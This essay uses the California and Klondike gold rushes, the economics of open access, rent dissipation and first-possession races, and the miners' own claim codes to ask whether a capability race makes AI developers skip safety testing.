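# Gold rushes and AI capability races: what California and the Klondike suggest about speed and care

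## What a gold rush is and why it becomes a race

In a gold rush, large numbers of people suddenly move to a place where gold has just been found, each hoping to claim a rich spot before others do. The best-known rush began in California in 1848, after James Marshall found gold at John Sutter's mill, and brought more than 170,000 people there by the end of 1850. Another began in 1896 on the Klondike, a river in north-western Canada.

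Journalists now call the boom in artificial intelligence a gold rush. *The AI boom is the biggest gold rush San Francisco's seen yet* (McNamee, Pfeiffer and Intagliata, 2026), which NPR ran in November 2026, is about the wealth that AI start-ups have brought to the Bay Area. A few months earlier, Hof (2026) applied the phrase to computer chips in *AI model mania and the new chip gold rush*. The phrase fits sudden wealth well, but it is harder to say whether we can also learn anything about safety from the comparison.

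Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train and run them on compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. A capability race is competition among AI developers, or among states, to reach more capable models before their rivals. Careful deployment means releasing or using a model only after it has passed tests and been given safeguards suited to its risks. The question is whether a boom of this kind makes careful deployment more or less likely. Gold rushes can help answer it only if what made miners hurry also affects AI companies, so this section first explains why miners hurried.

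### Loose gold on open ground

In a chapter for Cole and Ostrom (2012), *Property in Land and Other Resources*, the legal historian Andrea McDowell describes a gold rush as a gold discovery that attracts crowds. The gold has to lie near the surface, where people can get it out with simple tools they can afford. Such gold is called placer gold, which water has carried down from the mountains and left loose in gravel and stream beds. One person can dig and wash it with a shovel and a pan, whereas gold locked in quartz requires crushing the rock. People of modest means can therefore mine loose gold, and a sudden find brings them in before anyone has settled who owns the ground.

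The crowd becomes a race because the gold lies unevenly, and a few very rich spots give everyone a reason to get there first. The economic historians Karen Clay and Gavin Wright, in another chapter of Cole and Ostrom's volume, describe California's miners as racing to discover a limited number of rich, nonrenewable deposits. A miner typically worked a spot only long enough to judge it. Most were poor, so he kept moving in search of one of the legendary ones, well aware that many others were looking for the same few. Not every rush is like this. McDowell points out that people in Mongolia's recent gold rush hoped only for enough gold to feed their families that day. A field can therefore draw a crowd without being very rich.

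A miner's claim was the piece of ground he had the right to work, but the earliest California claims did not make him its owner. McDowell compares them to an armchair in a Starbucks. A customer can leave a coat on the chair while he fetches another coffee, but if he stays away too long and the place is crowded, somebody will take the seat. A miner could likewise leave his tools in the hole while he went for provisions, but if he stayed away too long, anyone without a claim could take over his. People called this claim jumping.

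In the first months, miners often lacked even that much protection. In October 1848 Walter Colton watched a miner strike gold while digging a hole for a tent pole. Others were soon digging around the spot with some forty picks, and the finder had no exclusive right to any of it. Economists call this open access, meaning that anyone may take the resource and no owner limits how many people do.

### How crowding uses up the surplus

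To see the effect of open access, suppose that a goldfield yields $1,000,000 of gold a season no matter how many people dig there, that each digger could earn $500 a season at other work, and that tools and travel cost nothing.

With a hundred diggers, each takes home $10,000. Together they give up $50,000 in other earnings, so the gold is worth $950,000 more than it costs to get. Economists call this surplus "rent", meaning the value a resource yields above the cost of getting it. That cost includes what the workers could have earned elsewhere.

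A newcomer hears about the $10,000 and becomes the hundred-and-first digger. He takes about $9,900, but the field yields no more gold than before. Everything he takes comes out of the other diggers' shares, about $99 from each, and the $500 of useful work he would have done elsewhere goes undone. He does not consider the other diggers' loss when he decides to come. Later newcomers reason the same way, and joining remains profitable until there are 2,000 diggers, who get $500 each. They are then no better off than if they had stayed at home. This loss of the surplus is called rent dissipation.

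| Diggers | Gold per digger | Earnings given up elsewhere | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| 500 | $2,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2,000 | $500 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 3,600 | $278 | $1,800,000 | −$800,000 |

The argument comes from the study of fishing. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called overexploitation of the sea was a symptom of the sea yielding no rent. As *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* summarises it, fishermen compete the rent away because nobody clearly owns the fish. Fisheries managers later acted on the argument by giving fishermen tradable quotas.

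*Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli, 2004) sets out the general form. Let f(x) be the output from a total effort x, and w what a unit of effort could earn elsewhere. A sole owner adds effort until the last unit produces only what it could earn elsewhere, f′(x) = w. Under open access, each entrant gets a share of the output in proportion to his effort, so he compares w with the average output per unit of effort. With very many entrants, effort grows until f(x)/x = w. The total output is then worth only what the same effort could have earned elsewhere, so there is no net gain. In the invented field, an extra digger adds no gold, so an owner would hire the fewest diggers who could do the job.

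The rent disappears completely only if the diggers are alike. A digger who could earn only $200 elsewhere still gains $300 when the field is full. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* describes how economists moved from early models in which the whole rent disappears to later theory and observation in which some users still earn rent. Lueck and Miceli add that the people who profit from open access have a reason to keep it open.

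So far the average digger breaks even. But McDowell reports that most miners in California lost money even at the height of the rush, and to explain that, the example needs unequal shares. Suppose ten lucky diggers take $80,000 each and everyone else shares the remaining $200,000. People who judged their chances correctly, and cared only about the average, would still stop coming at 2,000. But if each thinks he is twice as likely as he really is to hit one of the ten rich spots, the field will seem worth at least $500 until about 3,600 people are in it. By then the average take is $278, and a digger who misses the rich spots gets about $56. A liking for long odds would have a similar effect. In a passage that Econlib's *Adam Smith on Lotteries* reprints, Smith observed that anyone who buys all the tickets in a lottery is certain to lose. The diggers together hold all the tickets, and they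 give up $1,800,000 to get $1,000,000.

How far this applies to other booms depends on whether new entrants add anything. In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, the economist David Haddock contrasts the common resource with a monopolised market, where a new firm takes business from the old one but also increases output and lowers the price, so buyers gain more than the old firm loses. A new AI company adds models that people can use, so the reasoning about a fixed amount of gold does not fully apply to it, though its spending may still be excessive.

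### How first possession adds haste

Crowding would be wasteful even if everyone dug at a sensible pace. Haste is a separate waste that arises under a rule of first possession, which gives a thing to whoever takes it first. Two rivals are enough to produce this haste.

Haddock illustrates it with farmers in the East who want an empty plot in the West. The labour and equipment for one farm earn 200 a year in the East. They would earn less on the western plot now, but that figure rises by 10 every year as the western population grows, and it reaches 200 in year t. It is sensible to farm in the East until year t and then move.

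If the plot goes to the first person who occupies it, anyone who waits until year t will lose it to someone who moves sooner. A farmer who moves one year early gives up 10 and gets all the later gains. Another farmer expects this and moves two years early, and a third moves before him. At a discount rate of ten per cent (the rate at which people mark down future money), the process ends ten years before year t. The winner then starts work on land that yields 100 a year, half of what he was earning, and his losses over the ten years exactly cancel his later gains. Only one farmer ever occupies the plot, so it is never crowded, but starting too early still wipes out the whole surplus.

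In Lueck and Miceli's model, a resource yields R a year at the start, and the yield grows at rate g. Claiming it has a one-off cost C, and the interest rate r is higher than g. A claimant with no rivals waits until the yearly yield, Re^(gt) after t years, covers rC, the interest on the cost of claiming. Equally placed rivals claim earlier, as soon as the whole future stream of yields is worth the cost, when Re^(gt) = (r − g)C. With interest at ten per cent and growth at five per cent, the race brings the claim forward by about fourteen years.

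Under first possession, a gold field wastefully attracts too many people and makes them hurry. Anyone who can reach it may win a claim, so people keep coming as long as the prospects look better than staying at home. Since the rich spots go to whoever reaches them first, people also have a reason to set out sooner and dig faster than they otherwise would. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) distinguishes racing from overexploitation by what the first taker gets. If he gets the entire stock, such as a whole herd of bison, people race to claim it. If he gets only what he can carry off, such as the one bison he has shot, people take too much too fast. Gold fields fall between these cases, since a claim covers a small patch of the stock while the field around it stays open to the next arrival.

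Economists disagree about how bad such races are in practice. Lueck and Miceli list studies that found wasteful races in homesteading and water rights, and others that found little waste in homesteading, patents and mining. Part of the disagreement is about what a rush produces besides the resource people are after. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* examines settlers who claimed water in the American West without knowing the best places to divert it. Each claim gave later settlers information about the streams, and the study finds no basis for rent dissipation even in a rush to claim. Clay and Wright take a similar view of American mining. They accept that open access should in theory lead to "undue haste" and too much labour and capital, and that parts of the history fit this theory. But in their account, the larger picture is innovation in finding and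 extracting minerals, which built the world's leading mining sector.

Haddock generally opposes first possession but makes an exception for inventions. Land can be auctioned before anyone settles it because people know it is there, but nobody can auction an invention that nobody has thought of yet. Without some prize for coming first, few people would pay for the search. His compromise is the patent, a prize that expires. Even so, many researchers may do the early work while only one gets the patent and a large profit, leaving the others with losses. Frontier AI seems closer to invention than to unsettled land, which is a reason not to assume that all the money spent on it in a hurry is wasted.

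### Who pays for haste

Haste matters more for safety than crowding does. When 3,600 people dig a field that a hundred could have dug, the people who suffer most are the diggers, who chose to be there and wasted a season. Investors who back too many AI companies suffer roughly the same kind of loss.

Haste can also be a purely private mistake, as it is for the farmer who goes west ten years too soon. It endangers others when people save time by skipping precautions that protect somebody else. The harm is then an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who cause it. The standard illustration, which Lueck and Miceli take from the economist Ronald Coase, is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. If he pays nothing for the damage, the rancher keeps adding cattle as long as each one brings him any profit, and his herd grows too large. A tax or a liability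 rule would stop him sooner. So would a bargain with the neighbour, if one were easy to reach, but bargaining is seldom easy when the people at risk are numerous and scattered.

A developer that skips a month of testing an AI model gets the whole benefit of releasing it a month earlier. If the model then does harm, the developer bears only part of the loss, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, and whoever was harmed bears the rest. The share of the loss that developers bear is therefore as important as how fast they are moving. If companies had to pay for all the damage they caused, they would still hurry, but they would have a much stronger reason to keep the tests.

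Crowding affects safety indirectly, by creating more close rivals. In Lueck and Miceli's account of claiming races, a claimant with much lower costs than anyone else can wait until just before the nearest competitor would find it worth moving, and still keep the value of his advantage. As rivals' costs approach his, that advantage shrinks, and so does the time he can spend on anything except claiming first.

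## California, 1848–1852: who went and what they earned

The California rush was slow to start. Marshall found gold at Sutter's mill on 24 January 1848, and a San Francisco newspaper printed the news in March, but few of its readers left town. Crowds came only after several people who stood to gain from a rush had publicized the discovery.

### How the news spread

California's military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, wrote in his *Official Report on the Gold Mines* of August 1848 that Sutter and Marshall had agreed to keep their gold find secret until Sutter finished building a grist mill. Sutter had reason to worry about losing his workers. When Mason visited in July, Sutter had only two mechanics left and was paying them $10 a day.

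Sam Brannan, by contrast, stood to gain from spreading the news. He published a San Francisco newspaper, the *California Star*, and owned a store at Sutter's Fort, on the way to the diggings. In May he walked the streets of San Francisco with a bottle of gold dust, shouting the news. According to American Heritage, he came to town about 12 May, and fleets of boats left for the fort on the 14th and 15th. Passengers had to land there and continue on foot, and Brannan had already stocked his store with provisions and mining supplies. By 20 June, when Mason reached San Francisco, nearly all the men had gone.

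James Carson of Monterey thought the reports of gold were humbug until 10 May, when he saw a sack of nuggets, some as big as hens' eggs. James Rawls, who quotes Carson in his introduction to *A Golden State* (Rawls and Orsi, 1999), finds the same pattern wherever the news arrived. People first refused to believe it, then became all the more frantic because they had lost time doubting.

According to Clay and Wright, in Cole and Ostrom's volume, 2,000 copies of a special edition of Brannan's newspaper had reached Missouri by the end of July, and the *New York Herald* printed the news in August. President James Polk convinced the rest of the country on 5 December, when he said in his *Annual Message to Congress (1848)* that the accounts of gold would scarcely be believable if army officers had not confirmed them, and laid Mason's report before Congress. Polk also had a political reason to publicize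 the gold. He had just taken California from Mexico in a war, some of his opponents had wanted to make peace without keeping any of the territory except the port of San Francisco, and much of his message was about how valuable the new lands were.

Publishers and shipping companies followed him. Sherwood's *California*, a guidebook with an 1848 New York imprint, reprinted Mason's report and part of Polk's message and gave directions for getting to California. On 24 January 1849, a year to the day after Marshall's find, the *Herald* listed 47 companies of gold seekers, with 2,499 members in all, that were ready to leave.

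By then their information was badly out of date. Mason had seen the diggings in early July 1848, when about 4,000 people were at work. Most Americans first got reliable word of the gold in December. Those going overland then had to wait until April or May to set out, and hoped to arrive by September 1849, fourteen months after Mason's visit. According to *Wages in California during the Gold Rush* (Margo 2000), the easy gold near the first finds was gone by the second half of that year. Sherwood's readers also could not know how many other people were reading the same thing.

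### Who went

Most of the miners of 1848 came from California or from around the Pacific. Mason put their number at more than 4,000, over half of them Native Americans, many of whom worked for ranchers. Clay and Wright give a figure of 4,000 to 5,000 for June, a very large share of the men then living in California. Ngai points out in *The Chinese Question* that the first foreign miners came from Mexico, Chile and Hawaii. By some reports, half the men in Oregon came too.

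Migration was much larger in 1849 than in 1848. Between 5,000 and 6,000 wagons left Missouri that spring. Clay and Wright's cautious estimates are more than 101,000 overland migrants from 1848 to 1850 and 75,462 arrivals by sea in 1849 and 1850.

The best evidence on who went to California comes from the census. In *Migrating to Riches*, Clay and Jones (2008) combined data they collected from the 1850 and 1852 censuses with a public sample of the 1850 census to study who went and how they did there. By their count, 1.9 per cent of American-born men aged 20 to 40 were in California by the end of 1850. Clay and Wright think the true share was nearer 3.1 per cent, or about one young man in 32, because census takers missed people and the records of some counties are lost. They write that only wars have moved young men faster.

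A man's age, his literacy, and his home state's distance from California all affected his chances of going, and money very probably did too. In Rawls and Orsi's volume, Daniel Cornford puts the cost of the sea voyage from the East Coast at $300 to $1,000 and of the overland journey at about $300. Many eastern farmers and workers earned no more than $300 a year. Some pooled their savings or borrowed from relatives, but few of those who went were very poor.

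The migrants may also have been more willing than most people to take risks. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Gold Rush Ended, But Its Entrepreneurial Legacy Didn’t, Study Finds* describes research on census records from all the western gold rushes, not just California's. Before 1900, people from areas with a strong business tradition were 55 per cent more likely than others to move to a gold-rush county. The researchers suggest that the uncertainty may have attracted people who tolerated risk. That is plausible, but the 55 per cent figure is based on where the migrants came from, and nobody measured their own tolerance for risk.

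### What digging paid, and what other work paid

The men already in California in 1848 did extraordinarily well. Mason reported that at one set of diggings, four men with a cradle (a rocking box for washing gravel) averaged $100 a day between them. A skilled artisan in the East earned $1.50 for a twelve-hour day.

The men who made the most had others digging for them. Mason saw a gutter about a hundred yards long and four feet wide from which two men had taken $17,000. They had employed four white men and about a hundred Native Americans, and after a week they paid everyone off and kept $10,000. A rancher named Sinclair had cleared about $16,000 in five weeks with some fifty Native American workers, who had only willow baskets to wash the gold in. These stories helped draw the crowds of 1849, but a newcomer with a shovel and a pan could not expect to earn as much.

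For later years, Cornford and Maureen Jung report estimates of an average miner's daily takings in Rawls and Orsi's volume. These can be compared with the pay of ordinary labourers, which Margo estimated from army records. Army forts in California hired civilians before, during and after the rush, and their payrolls gave him 5,753 wage observations for 1847 to 1860. The mix of forts and jobs changed from year to year, so he used a regression to separate changes in wages over time from differences in place, season and type of worker. He then adjusted for prices to get real wages.

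| Period | Average miner's take per day | Labourer's wage per day | Labourer's real wage (1860 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 to February 1848 | — | $1.00 | 27 |
| Later 1848 | $20 | $4.00 | 122 |
| 1849 | $16 | $7.17 | 165 |
| 1850 | $10 | $4.20 | 96 |
| 1851 | $8 or less | $3.48 | 133 |
| 1852 | — | $3.32 | 97 |
| 1853 | $5 | $3.00 | 107 |
| 1860 | about $3 | $2.62 | 100 |

Labourers' real wages rose about sixfold between early 1848 and 1849. Men were leaving ordinary jobs for the mines, so anyone hiring a driver or a builder had to compete with what men could earn by mining. Then the migrants arrived, and in 1850 real wages fell by about two-fifths. Real wages jumped in 1851 because prices dropped suddenly, but prices rose again the next year.

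Wages never fell back to their level before the rush. In 1860 a labourer's pay still bought nearly four times what it had in 1847. Margo had expected a temporary shock to have a temporary effect. He attributes the lasting rise to California's move from the low-wage economy of Mexico and the Pacific coast into the high-wage economy of the northern United States, as investors put money into its farms and workshops after the rush.

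For this series, Margo had only wholesale prices and no data on rents, which may have risen steeply. His labourer's wage for late 1848 rests on one man at the San Francisco fort whose pay had quadrupled. The overall pattern is much more reliable than any single figure, since artisans' and clerks' wages also rose steeply and then fell.

The gap between miners' and labourers' earnings narrowed quickly. The average miner earned five times a labourer's wage in 1848, less than twice in 1853, and only a little more than a labourer by 1860. Rent dissipation would produce this pattern. But the comparison slightly overstates the support for that theory, because by the late 1850s most miners were themselves hired men, so the two figures measured nearly the same thing.

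Annual output shows a similar pattern. About 6,000 miners had dug $10 million of gold by the end of 1848, or some $1,700 each. Jung puts the peak in output in 1852, at $81 million, while Rawls puts it in 1854. By 1852 there were about 100,000 miners, so output was roughly $800 each. Their number stayed near that level for several years while output fell. The later arrivals plainly did add gold, unlike the newcomers to the invented field in the first section. But output had grown eightfold while the number of miners grew about seventeenfold, and somebody would otherwise have dug some of the newcomers' gold later.

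### Did most miners lose money?

McDowell states that most miners lost money even at the height of the rush, though she gives no figures. This could be true even at $10 or $16 a day, because those amounts are what a man washed out of the gravel before paying for anything.

Snow and high water usually limited work in the northern mines to the months from July to late November. A man who arrived in time for the 1850 season and earned the average $10 a day, working 26 days a month, would have made about $1,300. The cheapest journey out cost $300, and going home cost the same. A loaf of bread that sold for five cents in the East cost fifty to seventy-five cents in California. If his food and lodging came to $1.50 a day, he would have spent nearly $550 on them over the year. Without winter work, he would have got home with about $150. An eastern artisan would have earned around $450 that year,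 before paying for food.

A man who found half as much gold lost about $500. Most men found less than the average, because a few very rich finds raised it. Louise Clappe, who wrote from the mines as "Dame Shirley", called gold mining "Nature's great lottery scheme" in April 1852 and added that almost everyone she knew there seemed to have lost.

Clay and Jones found that the economic gains were generally small or even zero for miners, and large for people in other work. This supports McDowell's result but doesn't quite prove it. A gain of about zero for miners as a group is what one would expect if many lost and a few won a great deal. But a census misses those who died on the way and those who had already gone home, whether rich or broke. Many had gone home by 1852, and Clay and Wright note that total arrivals may have been 50% larger than the population the state counted that year.

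The historian Oscar Lewis estimated that fewer than one in twenty of the men who went home returned richer than they had left, a figure Rawls repeats in Rawls and Orsi's volume. That leaves out everyone who stayed in California, where wages were high, and some of them surely did better. Margo's labourers were paid whether or not anyone struck gold, so their rising wages don't show whether mining was a good bet. If anything, higher wages made mining a worse bet, since a man who panned for gold in 1849 gave up $7 a day in wages.

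None of these figures supports the hopes of 1849, and I put more weight on that agreement than on McDowell's "most" or Lewis's one in twenty.

### From pans to companies

At first a man needed no capital to get this gold, only a pick, a shovel and a tin pan, as Mason had told Washington. Within about two years that had changed. As the loose gold near the surface ran out, miners formed groups of four to eight to work cradles and build small dams. Larger groups formed joint-stock companies, in which each member held shares, to divert whole rivers from their beds. In 1853 several companies spent $3 million diverting 25 miles of the Yuba River.

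Quartz mining needed still more money, for shafts and crushing mills. In Rawls and Orsi's volume, Jung counts the mining and water corporations that Californians formed each year: two in 1850, 26 in 1851 and 53 in 1852. Their promoters used the press much as Brannan had. James Delavan, the secretary of the Rocky-Bar Mining Company, anonymously published a lively guide to the gold fields that praised the company's prospects without disclosing his connection to it.

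The investors did no better than the miners. British investors alone put in nearly $10 million, but few of the early corporations ever paid a dividend. The first mills wore out their crushing stamps within a few months, and much of the gold went to lawsuits. In 1853 outside investment collapsed, and companies had trouble raising money for the rest of the decade.

Companies took over the mining, and miners who could no longer make a living on their own went to work for them. The chance of making a fortune, which had drawn these miners to California, now belonged mostly to their employers. Cornford thinks a substantial majority of miners were working for wages by the late 1850s, though he has no reliable count.

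### Did the sellers get rich?

According to a popular saying, the people who made money in the gold rush were the ones who sold shovels. People now apply it to the companies that supply chips to AI developers.

Brannan is the best-documented case from the early rush. Mason reported that Brannan's store at Sutter's Fort took in $36,000 of gold for goods between 1 May and 10 July 1848. That was a huge sum for ten weeks, but Mason did not record what the goods had cost, so it does not show Brannan's profit. Sutter lost his workers but earned money as a landlord. Merchants paid him $100 a month for a single room, and a two-storey house at the fort rented for $500 a month as a hotel.

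The famous sellers are weaker evidence. Rawls lists Levi Strauss, Domingo Ghirardelli, John Studebaker and Philip Armour among those who prospered by "mining the miners", but he gives no figures for what any of them earned during the rush. They are also famous because their businesses lasted, and a list that leaves out the storekeepers who failed cannot show how a typical seller did.

Clay and Jones did find large gains for people outside the mines. In two mining towns, Grass Valley and Nevada City, half the businessmen in the 1860 census reported property worth more than $1,000, while only one miner in ten reported any property. But Clay and Jones's group includes everyone who was not a miner, both people who sold supplies and people who sold their labour, and an artisan at Margo's army forts earned about $12 a day in 1849. The businessmen may also have arrived with more money than the miners,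 in which case a miner who opened a shop could not have counted on doing as well.

Many migrants also set up stores in tents at the mining camps, and merchants shipped in goods from around the world. They had to order months ahead without knowing what the goods would fetch. In Margo's index, wholesale prices fell by 40 per cent between 1850 and 1851, rose by nearly a third the next year, and then fell again. A merchant whose goods arrived after prices had fallen could lose heavily.

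Many businesses eventually failed. PCGS's *The History of United States Coinage As Illustrated by the Garrett Collection* records 77 bankruptcies in 1854 and 197 in 1855, with debts of more than $8 million that year. Not all of these businesses supplied the mines. On 23 February 1855, San Franciscans rushed to withdraw their money, and several of the city's best-known banks closed, including Adams & Co., whose failure cost the most.

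## Mining codes: how California's miners made their own rules

The United States had just taken California from Mexico when the gold rush began, and until 1866 no federal law allowed anyone to mine its public land, so everyone who dug for gold there was legally a trespasser. The miners wrote their own rules, which Congress later adopted. Under most of these rules, a man could lose his claim if he stopped digging for more than a few days.

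### Why there was no mining law

In most countries, valuable minerals belonged to the ruler, who let people dig in return for a share. The United States began with a similar system. In 1785 Congress reserved a third of all gold, silver, lead and copper mines for the government. From 1824 the government gave lead miners around Galena, Illinois, exclusive permits to work particular areas. The miners had to take their ore to licensed smelters, who owed a ten per cent royalty.

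Karen Clay and Gavin Wright, in Cole and Ostrom's volume, describe how this system broke down. In the 1830s many smelters stopped paying, with help from government agents, who also fraudulently sold mineral land at the price of farmland. A mining boom from 1836 to 1840 brought in no revenue. The government tried again with Michigan copper, failed, and gave up in 1846. When the California rush began, the government had no staff left to run a leasing system.

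Mexican mining law let people acquire mines on other people's land. Colonel Mason, the military governor, abolished it on 12 February 1848 to protect landowners. Clay and Wright think he had not yet heard about the gold, but that is not certain. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, records that Sutter had sent a man to Mason a week earlier to ask for rights to the land around his mill. Mason did not replace the Mexican law with another mining law.

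He could hardly have enforced one. A soldier earned $7 a month, and many deserted for the mines. Mason threatened to arrest miners as trespassers unless they helped him catch deserters, but the threat failed. Civilian government was no stronger. Each town had an alcalde, who combined the powers of judge, lawmaker and executive, according to *California Without Law* (2023). Umbeck tells of a jailer who tried to hand over ten Native American prisoners to his alcalde and found that the alcalde had left for the mines. The jailer took the prisoners to the gold fields and made them dig for him.

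In 1849 the US Senate debated selling the gold land in lots of at least two acres, at a minimum of $1.25 an acre. Senator Thomas Hart Benton objected that gold was scattered so irregularly that mining was more like hunting than farming, so miners needed permits to search, not land of their own. A bill of 1850 would have charged $1 a month for a permit to work a plot thirty feet square. Several senators opposed any sale because they expected the rich to buy all the land. As McDowell recounts, the government never introduced either the sales or the permits. Politicians from the new western states then resisted anything that might slow mining or take revenue out of the region.

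The government therefore relied on private prospectors to find the gold and let them keep all of it. At Galena's ten per cent rate, the government would have been owed about $8 million of the $81 million in gold that California produced in 1852.

### How a claim worked

The rules began as habits, such as leaving tools in a hole to keep a claim to it. In September 1849 a miner named Felix Wierzbicki wrote that diggers left one another between four and ten feet of space, depending on how crowded and rich the ground was. He reported that most people complied, though nobody had formally agreed to the practice.

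Formal rules often followed a quarrel. Umbeck quotes a forty-niner whose camp had no rules in its first week, when fifteen or twenty men were working well apart. Then two men whose diggings had come close together argued about the size of their claims. Friends of one of them went round the camp, which by then had at least fifty people, asking for a meeting. The miners elected a chairman, marked out a district about three miles long and two miles wide, and decided how much ground each man could hold.

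Under a typical code, a newcomer looked for unoccupied ground, drove in stakes and posted a notice with his name, the date and the claim's boundaries. Many codes also required him to register the claim with a local recorder, although McDowell thinks miners largely ignored this. The first codes allowed him a plot ten to fifteen feet square, about the size of the hole he would have dug anyway. He could stake only one claim. Some districts let him buy more, but the older rule seems to have been one claim per man, however he got it.

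He then had to keep digging. The codes limited how long he could stay away before others could jump his claim, often to three or five days. The code of Jackass Gulch, from about the end of 1849, let a miner hold his claim while there was no water to wash the gravel, provided he renewed his notice every ten days. Once there was enough water, he lost the claim after five days' absence unless illness, an accident or some other "reasonable excuse" had kept him away.

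Miners found ways around the one-claim rule. Some companies staked extra claims for members who did not exist and, if asked, could say the missing men were out on errands. Others pretended to sell claims to one another. To stop this, Warren Hill's code required witnessed bills of sale and sworn statements about absent partners. In a more innocent evasion, an employer could buy a claim in a worker's name and pay him to dig it. Workers seldom if ever took over such claims, because most preferred a guaranteed six dollars a day to the gamble of mining for themselves.

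### What the codes covered and left out

Clay and Wright collected 147 codes from 1849 to 1880, roughly 30 per cent of all the codes that miners wrote. They focused on 52 from 1850 to 1852 and counted how many contained each kind of provision.

| Provision | Codes containing it (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Size of a claim | 52 |
| Number of claims a miner could stake | 47 |
| Requirement to work the claim | 42 |
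| A recorder | 42 |
| Sale or transfer of claims | 36 |
| Requirement to record the claim | 33 |
| Marking the claim | 30 |
| Settling disputes | 24 |
| Claims by companies | 12 |
| Extra ground for the discoverer | 10 |
| Boundaries of the district | 9 |
| Exceptions to the work requirement | 8 |
| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |
| Definition of abandonment | 4 |
| Rights to water | 3 |
| Rights to additional land | 3 |
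| How to call a meeting | 2 |
| How to change the rules | 1 |

The codes had large gaps. More than half had no procedure for settling disputes, and only four defined abandonment, though a miner could lose his claim by abandoning it. Clay and Wright infer that miners wrote down only what they needed to add to customs everyone already knew. Judges also relied on those customs. From 1851 a state law allowed courts to decide mining cases by the customs and rules of the local diggings, if they didn't conflict with other laws.

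Nothing on the list concerns harm to people outside the district, though the list covers only the most common provisions and a few codes may have gone further. Miners did make rules against harming one another, such as the Gold Mountain code in Nevada County, which punished anyone who threw dirt or rock onto another man's claim. But miners made these rules at their own meetings, and the farmers downstream, whose land mining debris later buried, had no say in them.

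Miners also did not always follow the written rules. Limbaugh (2022), in *Mining Camp Democracy*, examined thousands of claim records from Bannack, Montana, and Boise Basin, Idaho, two gold camps of the 1860s. Ordinary miners averaged 3.5 claims each in the Montana records and 1.5 in the Idaho ones. The recorders, who knew first where prospectors had staked new ground, averaged 21 and 23. One Montana recorder, Leonard Gridley, held claims on 113 different veins in a single district, although local codes commonly allowed one per district. He later sold his claims in New York for $15,000. Recorders in the early California camps may have had less opportunity to profit this way, since a plot of loose gravel was harder to sell to distant investors than a vein of ore.

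### Why the miners chose these rules

Scholars disagree about why the miners settled on small claims that a man had to keep working.

The economist John Umbeck starts from the premise that people will agree on rights to land only when it is valuable enough to justify the effort of meeting, bargaining, and keeping others off. In 1848 California had at most about 10,000 miners and plenty of good ground, and Umbeck could find no agreement from that year giving anyone an exclusive right to a particular piece of it. Such agreements appeared in 1849, when many more miners arrived.

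Umbeck also treats voting as a substitute for fighting. If miners were about equally good with guns, the larger side would win any fight, so the smaller side might as well accept a vote. In a later book, which McDowell describes, Umbeck argued that the size of claims also matched what fighting would have produced. A miner would fight for more ground only until the time he spent fighting was worth more to him than the extra ground. Rational miners could foresee the result and agree to it without a fight.

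One of Umbeck's own cases supports part of this. At a rich river bar, men without claims far outnumbered the claim holders. The men without claims called a meeting and voted to cut every claim to forty feet, and the holders could not stop them. But the majority then let everyone choose a claim in order of arrival. If only force had mattered, the majority would have had no reason to let the outnumbered first-comers choose first.

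The general claim about fighting is harder to support. Americans almost never fought one another over claims, so the codes cannot be compared with the results of fights. McDowell adds that the main risk of a fight among armed men is being shot, which cannot be measured in lost hours of digging. Two-thirds of the codes in Umbeck's later study date from after the rush. The timing of the first agreements is better evidence, but it fits any theory in which crowding creates a need for rules.

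Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, argue that the miners could agree because they already shared ideas of fairness, such as majority rule, trial by jury and first come, first served. These ideas served as focal points, solutions that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. This explains the order in which miners chose claims on the river bar, but it explains the work requirement less well. As McDowell points out, people in the eastern states thought it perfectly fair to buy as much land as they liked and leave it idle.

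That requirement may have come from Mexico. Clay and Wright quote the lawyer Henry Halleck, who wrote in 1860 that California's miners had mostly adopted the principles of Spanish and Mexican law, under which a man who discovered a mine could keep it as long as he worked it. Mexicans were a minority at the early meetings, but they had more mining experience than most of the newcomers. If Halleck was right, the miners had brought back part of the law that Mason abolished.

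McDowell doubts that any one culture produced California's mining rules, because miners who have never heard of them follow very similar ones. The anthropologist David Cleary spent two years among gold miners in the Brazilian Amazon in the 1980s. Their claims were about five metres square, or ten for men with motor pumps, and a miner who stopped working his claim could lose it. The discoverer of a new field assigned the first claims and collected about ten per cent of what they produced, until later arrivals refused to pay and soon everyone stopped. In Benin, West Africa, a man who sinks a shaft has a right to it only while he works it.

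McDowell attributes the rules to the way surface gold is deposited. Keeping crowds away from it would take armed guards day and night, and heavy machinery is of little use at a remote site where the gold may soon run out, so no one can profitably hold more ground than he can dig. She admits that scholars have studied very few of the past century's gold rushes. Australia and Canada also borrowed the system from California, so their use of it doesn't show that it arises independently. Local custom still affects the details. In Benin, a man who finds gold in an abandoned shaft may have to compensate the man who dug it, whereas Californians never compromised in this way.

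Clay and Wright (2004) argue in *Order Without Law* that the mining codes dealt as much with the rights of claim jumpers as with those of claim holders, and that this left miners chronically insecure and often in court. Umbeck's work had led many scholars to think that the codes made claims secure.

Their explanation is that miners racing for a few rich spots seldom kept a claim for long, so each could imagine jumping a claim as easily as holding one. Men without claims could also vote, and the likeliest way to win their support was to promise that the early arrivals could not keep the whole district. According to *Stephen J. Field and Public Land Law Development in California, 1850-1866*, some of the first prospectors had tried to control enormous tracts and rent them to others.

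The codes support this view. In the one that miners in Tuolumne County adopted in September 1851, seven of the nine articles restricted the claim holder. Under the Gold Mountain code of December 1850, miners could keep their claims through the winter without working them. The 1851 revision had much stricter rules for marking claims, and miners lost any claim they had not recorded by October. But nobody knows how the votes at such meetings were divided, so this account of the miners' motives remains a reasonable guess.

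But Umbeck has good evidence that miners expected to keep their claims. They spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ditches and sluices that might not pay for months or years, and some bought claims for thousands. The two accounts are compatible if a claim was fairly safe while its holder was working it and unsafe as soon as he stopped.

### What happened to a miner who stopped

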